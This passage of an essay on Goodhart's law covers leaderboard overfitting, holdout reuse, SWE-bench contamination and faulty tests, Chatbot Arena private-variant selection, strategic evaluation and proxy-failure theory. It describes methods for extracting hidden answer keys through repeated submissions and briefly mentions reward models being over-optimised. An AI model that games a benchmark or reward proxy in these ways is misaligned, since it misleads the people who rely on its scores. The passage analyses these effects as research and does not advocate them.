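If the contest publishes exact scores, the entrant can work faster by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score goes up or down. This reveals the entire answer key in about 1,000 tries. Rounding scores to whole percentage points blocks this method, because a single answer is worth only a tenth of a point. But Blum and Hardt prove that the majority vote still works if the rounding error is no more than 1/√n for n hidden questions, which is about 3 points here.

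### Rationing the scores

An organiser can slow this leak without hiding how the contest works. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can see at most 100 improvements however many sheets they submit, so most submissions reveal almost nothing.

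The error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden questions. The Ladder's error grows no faster than about (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below roughly √(log k / n), so some leakage is unavoidable.

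They tested the Ladder on a simulated contest with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. Under the majority-vote attack, an ordinary leaderboard soon showed scores far better than chance, though the same submissions did no better than chance on the other 8,000. The Ladder's scores were only slightly wrong.

The method is weaker against an entrant with many accounts, because each account has its own previous best. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

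*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses a similar problem in data analysis. A researcher sets aside part of the data, the *holdout*, to check a result found in the rest, the training data. The first check is unbiased, but if the researcher then adjusts the analysis and checks again, the analysis starts to fit chance patterns in the holdout too.

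In their method, the researcher can check results against the holdout only through a program. If a result is about the same in the holdout as in the training data, the program only confirms this; otherwise, it gives the holdout figure with random noise added. A researcher whose results hold up therefore learns very little about the holdout from the checks. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe checks grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size.

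Both methods make the rule public and control how quickly the draw leaks. They support the game-theoretic reading in one respect, because an organiser who answers every query exactly reveals her move even if she keeps the questions hidden.

### Ten years with the same photographs

In practice, reusing a test often does far less damage than these attacks could. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. Scores on the public leaderboard differed from those on a separate hidden set by about as much as chance would produce. Blum and Hardt suggest that if people use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

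The best-known evidence on longer reuse comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade comparing programs on the same test images from two collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Programs were less accurate on the new sets than on the old ones, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

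The programs scored lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. If a decade of fitting programs to the old images had inflated the scores, later programs should have lost most of their advantage on the new ones, and they didn't. AlexNet, an early program, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet images and 44.0% on the new ones. The best program on the old images scored 82.9% on those and 72.2% on the new ones. Its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2.

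Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the images they had collected, accuracy returned almost to its original level. So the old test exaggerated how well programs would do on fresh photographs, but it remained a good guide to which program was better, despite heavy competitive pressure. This is evidence against the view that a measure must stop being good once it becomes a target.

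The ImageNet result doesn't show that tests are safe to reuse in general. Researchers learned about the ImageNet test mostly through scores, which is a slow way to learn what a test contains. A language model trained on text from the public internet may take in a test's questions and answers directly.

### Leaked problems and faulty ones

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, in which the systems try to fix problems in real software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Because the projects are public, so are the fixes programmers eventually made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends a different one.

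The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It audited 27.6% of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a programmer who solved all 500 correctly could score only 84%.

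Leaked tests raise the scores of systems that don't deserve to pass. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Faulty tests are a separate problem, because they lower the scores of systems that deserve to pass. A test can have both problems. If it accepts only the original programmer's version of a fix, a system that saw that version in training may pass where a better programmer would fail, so a high score on those problems could reflect memory rather than skill.

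Secrecy would have helped with the leaks, but it can't repair a test that rejects right answers. It would also have made the faults harder for outsiders to find, since they could not have compared the problems with the tests.

### A leaderboard with no fixed questions

Chatbot Arena seems almost immune to leaks because it has no answer key and receives new questions every day. Visitors type any request they like, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each language model.

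Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site nevertheless gave a few companies an advantage by letting them enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they liked. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much this practice could help, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

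The margin of error on each rating was about 20 points, so the copies' ratings differed only by luck, and choosing the highest-rated copy takes advantage of that luck. If the random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, which fits that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high. This is the same effect as picking the best of 100 guesses, with votes in place of hidden answers. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, and Singh and colleagues couldn't see their private ratings, so nobody outside Meta can say how much the company gained.

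Some companies also collected far more of the visitors' requests than others did. When the researchers raised the Arena's share of a model's training examples from none to 70%, its win rate on a separate test of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. The model had become good at the kind of request Arena visitors make, much as pupils in the urban district had become good at Test B's type of question.

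Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so their complaints about unequal treatment partly concern a competition they were in. But the test with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They mainly recommend that the site publish every score, including those from private tests, and not allow any to be withdrawn. Here secrecy made the ratings misleading, because readers saw the best result without knowing how many attempts it took.

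### A new draw every round

An evaluator can replace a fixed benchmark with a fresh random draw each time. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask what this achieves when a developer knows about some useful tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. The evaluator moves first by announcing how it will pick and score tasks. The developer then decides what its model will be good at, after which the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score, and the evaluator wants a model that does well on the tasks people actually have.

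If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on any others. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer prepares for any task it believes might be in the set, which can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know exist. In the two-topic exam, the student learned topic B because it might come up. Here the student also learns a topic C that isn't on the examiner's list, because the student assumes the examiner has thought of it.

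How well this works depends on what the developer believes. Say that half of what users need is coding, 30% is writing and 20% is medical advice, but the developer expects draws of 60%, 30% and 10%. The *total variation distance* between the two, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.1. Truong and colleagues prove that users lose at most four times this distance multiplied by the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. If scores run from 0 to 1, the most users can lose in this example is 0.4. No loss can exceed 1 on that scale, so the bound rules nothing out once the distance reaches 0.25.

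A score based on one task is also extremely noisy. Drawing k tasks from a large set divides the variance by k, but the developer then sees k tasks each round. The table uses their formulas for a world of 400 tasks. Its last two columns give the weight the developer puts on past draws, rather than on its original belief, when deciding what to prepare for.

| Tasks drawn per round | Standard deviation of the score, compared with one task | Weight on past draws after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
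|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 2% | 20% |
| **4** | 50% | 9% | 50% |
| **32** | 18% | 44% | 89% |

As the weight on past draws rises, the developer narrows its effort to what the evaluator actually tests. The theorem sets an upper limit on the resulting loss but doesn't prove that the loss reaches it. In simulations based on questions from a broad knowledge test, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round.

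The loss shrank again only when the evaluator kept looking for gaps, for example through users' complaints, and shifted its draws towards them, which changes the rule. So even in a model built to show the value of hidden tests, secrecy only gives the evaluator time to make the test cover more of what matters. In practice this may be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a prominent public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

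They also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round. If the evaluator replaces a tenth of its draw each round and scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula gives two tasks. The published score would then have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, which is too imprecise for any leaderboard. The formula adds the variance and the possible loss from narrow preparation with equal weight. Anyone who needs precise rankings would weight the variance more heavily and accept faster leakage.

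A hidden test can also reward the wrong skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of evaluators, developers and users, with language models making some of the decisions. Moving from public to private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. Whether scores moved closer or further depended on which skills the private tests gave more credit for.

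Developers may not need to see the hidden questions to train for them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that if a task is specified precisely enough to score automatically, developers can train on the same kind of task. Some platforms are now used for both testing and training. A company can train on thousands of tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones, as teachers in Texas prepared pupils for new questions by having them practise on old ones.

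## Is there one principle behind all the cases?

Teachers drill predictable questions, lucky candidates rise to the top of a list, and developers train on problems that resemble the hidden ones. In each case, people learn less from a score than they thought they did. Those who call Goodhart's law deep believe such cases have something important in common, but they can mean three different things by that.

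The law might be *universal*, so that every measure gets worse once someone makes it a target. It might describe a *common mechanism*, so that the same process is behind all the cases. Or it might be *predictive*, so that someone who knows the law can forecast things about schools or banks that a specialist would have missed. A claim can have one of these properties without the others. For example, "everyone dies" is universal, but people die of many things, and knowing it doesn't help a doctor work out who is ill.

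### Does every measure fail?

Davies's two counterexamples, the thermostat and the count of smallpox cases, challenge the idea that Goodhart's law is universal. In both, the measure is so close to the goal that one can hardly change without the other. In a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies gives further evidence that Goodhart didn't oppose targets in general. Goodhart was an international adviser on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting.

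Davies then argues more generally that outputs are what a manager wants and inputs are what the manager has to spend, so neither stands in for anything else and neither can be gamed. He accepts that both may be hard to measure accurately, but considers that a different problem from Goodhart's law.

Under the same post, a reader objects that nobody can count smallpox cases directly. Officials count detected cases, which they can lower by testing less, or reported cases, which they can lower by frightening the people who report them. The reader adds that holding a central bank accountable for inflation works partly because the bank doesn't compile the inflation figures.

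This objection seems to succeed even on Goodhart's 1975 wording, which Davies prefers. The link between reports and infections is a statistical regularity, so it can collapse under pressure too. Even a thermostat can fail this way if it is mounted just above the only heater. It will read about 20°C all winter, while the far side of the room gets colder whenever the temperature outside drops.

Showing that a measure *can* fail doesn't show that it *will*. A well-placed thermostat works for decades, and a ministry can give districts a reason to look for cases by paying them for each one they find. The universal claim is therefore false if it means that every target stops being a good measure.

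A weaker claim is hard to deny. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), the neuroscientist Braganza argued that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors, which suggests that all such systems are *susceptible* to Goodhart's law. But to be useful, a theory has to explain which measures fail and how badly.

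### Rats, brains and peacocks

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues make the most ambitious case for a common mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*. Their first example is from Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government feared plague and offered a reward for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, it paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people began to notice live rats without tails, perhaps because the catchers had left them to breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the government ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than ever.

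In their terms, a *regulator* with a goal rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. Neither the regulator nor the agents need to be people.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | What the reward or selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hanoi** | Fewer rats | Tails delivered | Residents who breed rats |
| **Schools** | Knowledge | Test scores | Lessons in exam technique |
| **Addiction** | The person's wellbeing | Dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to track how valuable an action is | Brain connections that lead to drug use |
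| **Peacocks** | Healthy offspring | A showy tail | Genes for larger tails |

The mechanism depends on what causes the proxy and the goal. Studying a topic on the exam raises both a student's knowledge and the score. Reading about a topic that never comes up raises only knowledge, and learning to eliminate wrong options raises only the score. Rewarding the score encourages students to practise exam technique as well as study, and may leave them less time for wider reading.

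John and colleagues expect this pressure wherever the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that there are many ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal equally well. This can happen without anyone intending it. Addictive drugs, for example, act directly on the dopamine signal, so the brain overvalues drug use. If this account is right, the exam as a game between teacher and examiner is a special case of a process that also occurs without players.

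The account is most informative about why some proxies remain useful under pressure. Some are hard to fake because the goal produces them. A tiger can only scratch a tree as high as it can reach, so the height of the marks is a fair guide to its size. Other proxies inflate but stay informative. If all grades rise by the same amount, employers can raise their requirements and still pick the same people, at least until the best students reach the top of the scale.

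Competition can also act on the regulator. In a 2023 University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?*, Braganza gives the example of a firm whose internal targets lead it to make unusable products. The managers know that such a firm won't survive, so they have more reason to notice when a target goes wrong than managers of an institution that can't go bankrupt. If so, the same bonus scheme should do more damage in a protected organisation than in a competitive one. But competition only keeps the firm's targets in line with profit, and Braganza adds that profit is itself a proxy for welfare.

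Another prediction in the interview is that systems based on proxies become more complicated over time. For example, a hospital adds a second measure to catch what the first one missed, then a third to correct the second, and hires more administrators to collect them. Researchers could check both predictions against records from firms and hospitals.

### How much does the theory explain?

Parts of the theory are nearly true by definition. John and colleagues define a complex system as one with many causal routes to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. But an imperfect proxy is one with causes that the goal doesn't share, so saying that proxies fail in complex systems adds little to saying that they fail when people can raise them without serving the goal. To test the link between complexity and failure, someone would have to measure complexity separately, for example by counting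 the tasks in a job, and then see whether bonuses work worse in more complex jobs. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this link.

Their third proposition is that the proxy will diverge from the goal when nothing counterbalances or constrains the pressure. It has a similar weakness, because if a proxy stays accurate, a supporter can always suppose that some constraint was present. The proposition is testable only if they name the constraint beforehand, as they do with competition between firms.

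They also try to fit the four kinds of failure into their scheme. They argue that luck at the top of an exam list and odd behaviour at extreme values are errors of *inference*, which become failures in the world once someone acts on them. The other two, causal and adversarial, are problems of *control* and differ only in who or what raises the proxy.

Luck fits this scheme quite well. It raises a candidate's score without raising ability, so an employer who selects on scores also selects on luck. But the employer can't tell from the scheme whether stricter selection will help or hurt. That depended on how common extreme errors were, and stricter selection helped with one exam and hurt with the other, though both fit the scheme equally well.

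The central bank that offsets every warning of inflation doesn't seem to fit this mechanism at all. It rewards nobody for raising or lowering credit growth, and its policy doesn't favor any alternative way of producing credit growth. Since this case fits Goodhart's 1975 sentence so closely, a mechanism that excludes it can't explain everything the sentence describes. The mechanism may still explain most cases in which someone rewards or selects by a proxy.

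### What the commentators said

In an invited commentary published with the article, George Ainslie questions the example of addiction. The brain selects good habits and addictions by the same reward process, so he thinks only their timing can distinguish them. An addictive preference is temporary, and the person later regrets it. He also points out that evolutionary fitness and welfare can conflict. Birth control, for example, increases people's welfare but reduces the number of their offspring.

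This is a problem for the theory, which John and colleagues say works whether the brain's goal is fitness, utility or wellbeing. If observers can choose the goal, they can also decide whether a failure has occurred. In Hanoi, at least, the government had announced that it wanted fewer rats.

In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) argues that the article still lacks a fully general account. He proposes that proxy failure is a feature of all systems that control something and adapt, and that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how wide a view the observer takes. The rat bounty, for example, was a success for the residents who bred rats. This makes the theory more general but even less useful for judging when a school should worry.

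Other commentators mostly applied the idea rather than extending it. In *Proxy failures in practice*, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) apply it to the evaluation of scientists and find that it can sharpen the analysis, as long as it doesn't hide other harms that proxies cause. For example, a university might count publications accurately, with nobody gaming the count, and still make its researchers miserable. Sacco (2024) thinks economic policies will keep producing proxy failures as long as economists' models ignore human biology.

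*Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentaries, concludes that their range has confirmed the main proposition, and suggests a new field called "proxynomics". That conclusion seems too strong. Experts from many fields recognised the pattern, which shows that it is easy to recognise, but people also see similarities between unrelated things. A shared mechanism would be more convincing if a result from one field had correctly predicted a surprising result in another. In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza planned to examine whether the mathematical models from different disciplines could be unified, so at that point the cases were still united mostly by vocabulary.

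### Is it all overfitting?

Another candidate for the common mechanism is *overfitting* in machine learning. Developers train a program on one set of examples and test it on another. At first its performance improves on both. If training continues, the program may keep improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones, because it has begun to fit accidental features of the training set. Performance on the training examples is the proxy, and performance on new examples is the goal.

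Some people who work on machine learning draw a stronger law from this, that if someone optimises a proxy effectively enough, the goal will become worse than before rather than just stop improving. They also expect the remedies to work in other fields. Developers often stop training when performance on separate examples begins to fall, so a school might stop raising the stakes when scores on an audit test begin to fall. Developers also add random noise to make accidental features harder to fit, and the equivalent in a school would be a quiz on an unannounced day. The game-theoretic reading recommends something similar, but the argument here doesn't involve an opponent.

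The stronger law is not true in general. In the exam with normally distributed luck, stricter selection kept raising the average ability of the candidates selected. The ranking of image-recognition programs also held up through a decade of competition on the same photographs.

The analogy is also weak because ordinary overfitting happens when developers have too few examples of the right task, and more examples usually fix it. A thousand more written questions won't fix a Spanish exam that never tests speaking. Overfitting is a good model of an exam whose questions are too few or too predictable, but a weaker model of one that doesn't test the right skills.

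Some results from machine learning have no obvious equivalent elsewhere. A program just large enough to fit every training example often does badly on new ones, while a far larger program may do well. It is hard to see what this would mean for a school, since one that cares only about test scores would presumably still do harm if it got much better at raising them.

### A lender who publishes the formula

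A narrower theory can make more precise predictions. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model the law as a game in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. A statistician estimates a relation from unmanipulated past data and publishes it as a formula for judging people. Those people then alter their data, at a cost, to get a more favourable prediction. The statistician is the leader in a leader–follower game, like the examiner who commits to an essay.

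Suppose a lender finds that past borrowers' creditworthiness was, on average, 10 + 2x, where x is the number of months' expenses they had saved. New applicants can exaggerate their savings by a months at a cost of 2a², measured in the same points as the score. Each chooses a to maximise

2a − 2a²

and so exaggerates by half a month. This raises the score by 1 point and costs the applicant half a point. The formula now rates everyone 1 point too high.

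In general, if the formula gives savings a weight of b and exaggerating by a costs ca²/2, the error is b²/c, so doubling the weight quadruples the error. Neither the popular slogan nor the theory of proxy failure gives such a figure.

The lender can correct the error by publishing 9 + 2x instead. Every prediction is then as accurate as it would have been with honest data, even though everyone knows the formula and exaggerates. The applicants keep exaggerating because one who reports honestly saves half a point in effort but is rated a full point too low. They all spend effort exaggerating, and none of them gains anything.

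The right correction depends on what makes cheating difficult. If the difficulty depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate their savings, people with more savings exaggerate by more months, so the lender has to reduce the weight on savings instead of the starting value. With comparable numbers, the weight falls from 2 to about 1.46.

Hennessy and Goodhart also show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will give the data more weight than is best for society, because the wasted effort falls on the applicants. Averaging different formulas reduces this waste. If one formula puts a weight of 2 on savings and another puts a weight of 2 on time in the current job, their average puts 1 on each. If the two are equally hard to exaggerate, this halves the applicants' wasted effort.

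The perfect correction works only because all applicants face the same cost and the lender knows it. If half the applicants could exaggerate more easily, at a cost of a², they would gain 2 points while the others gained 1. Lowering every score by 1.5 would then leave the first group rated half a point too high and the others half a point too low. Giving less weight to savings would shrink these errors, but it would also lose some of the information that savings provide.

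Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart’s Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, apply a similar model to loans. Lenders in regulated markets often have to explain their scores to customers, so they can't hide the formula. Borrowers decide whether to raise their reported figure by a fixed amount, and the cost of doing so varies by borrower. If the figure predicted repayment to begin with, the old estimates become unstable. But the figure keeps some weight in any formula that remains accurate after borrowers respond to it, so the regularity shifts without collapsing completely.

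Their most surprising result is that a lender may do best to *encourage* manipulation. If some borrowers add 5 to their figure and others don't, a report of 20 could mean a true 20 or a true 15. If everyone adds 5, the lender can subtract 5 from every report and recover the true figures. When the figure is a strong enough predictor, the lender gains by giving it extra weight, so that all borrowers find exaggerating worthwhile. When the figure is a weak predictor, the lender should reduce its weight to discourage exaggeration.

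These models give the game-theoretic reading a clear mechanism and testable predictions, but they don't support the advice to keep quiet, because the lender publishes the formula and corrects for the response. The models also cover only failures in which someone responds to the measure. If an employer uses a secret exam and hires candidates who scored well by luck, there is no manipulation to correct for. The models explain fewer cases than the theory of proxy failure does, though they explain more about each one. That may suit a lender, but it is a poor basis for calling the whole law elementary game theory.

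### A law without instructions

In *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think*, the business writer Cedric Chin complains that the popular slogan describes a phenomenon without telling anyone what to do about it. He prefers a narrower version, in which people under pressure to meet a target can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. A Hacker News discussion (2024) credits the ideas to W. Edwards Deming, Donald Wheeler and Brian Joiner, who wrote earlier on quality and statistics.

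In Chicago, a teacher who found a better way to teach fractions improved the system. Moving weak pupils into special education, where their scores often didn't count, distorted the system, and changing answer sheets distorted the data. A department that distinguishes these responses can train teachers to encourage the first, count every pupil's score to discourage the second, and send outside supervisors to discourage the third. None of these remedies requires keeping the questions secret.

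The list is useful because its scope is limited. It is based on the assumption that people respond to pressure, so it leaves out luck and successful control, and it can't be used to predict how many teachers will choose each response. Chin's version is a checklist for managers, and it can be a good one whether or not a single principle underlies it.

A measure can stay useful after it can no longer improve. A health ministry would be foolish to stop looking at its count of smallpox cases just because the count had reached zero. In a forum thread about the essay *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, a reader goes too far in arguing that a measure becomes useless whether it improves until it can't improve further, fails to improve, or gets worse. The reader concludes that the law does offer guidance, because it tells managers to plan to replace their measures.

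In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies gives similar but more cautious advice to managers who can't avoid proxies. Davies recommends using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than punish. Davies also argues that managers who worry about Goodhart's law usually have a deeper problem, which is that they don't trust the people who do the work. On this view the law is "not really a law" but a warning that the manager is trying to control too much.

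### What counts as failure?

All these positions assume that someone can tell when a proxy has failed, and a sceptic can ask how. To show that optimising a test score made education worse, a researcher needs some standard for education. If that standard is precise enough to compare two schools, it's also a measure and may have the same faults as the test. The same question applies to any better standard the researcher finds.

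This regress also arises in actual research. Koretz and colleagues judged a district's test by giving pupils other tests. Gao and colleagues judged small reward models by a larger one, which was itself only a model trained on human preferences. In each study, the researchers observed two measures diverging.

The audit tests still had an advantage over the tests they checked, because nobody had attached rewards to them. Goodhart's law is about measures under pressure, so a researcher can accept it and still use an unpressured measure to check a pressured one. The unpressured measure can be imperfect as long as its faults are different, and several such measures are better than one. In the small Texas sample, three other tests largely agreed about schools, but the state's math test didn't match the open-ended one. Researchers can use this kind of evidence to identify a faulty measure without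 a perfect record of what pupils know.

The method fails if all the available measures share a fault. For example, if none of the tests of a school's Spanish teaching includes conversation, their results can agree closely and all be wrong.

The regress also doesn't show that there is no goal. A health ministry sees only reported cases, but it knows what it would mean for nobody to have smallpox. The goal of education is less clear, because people disagree about it. Some goals make no sense, such as a head teacher's wish for every pupil to score above the school's average, which is impossible on any test. Manheim lists confused or incoherent goals as a separate cause of bad metrics, alongside unsuitable data, imperfect correlations and perverse incentives. Treating them separately seems right, because a proxy can't diverge from a goal that nobody has.

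The regress therefore supports a limited version of the general reading. It gives reason to expect that an improved measure will often still be imperfect, and that Davies's advice to target the thing you care about will often be impossible to follow exactly. But it counts against the claim that *every* measure fails, because checking that claim requires a trusted standard. If someone defends the claim by calling every standard a failed proxy, no evidence could count for or against it.

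The game-theoretic reading has the same difficulty, though the payoff tables make it harder to see. In the two-topic exam, the examiner got one point for each topic the student had learned. Someone had to decide that the topics mattered equally and that an outsider could tell when a student had learned one. The examiner has to supply these payoffs before game theory can be used to work out what the players will do.
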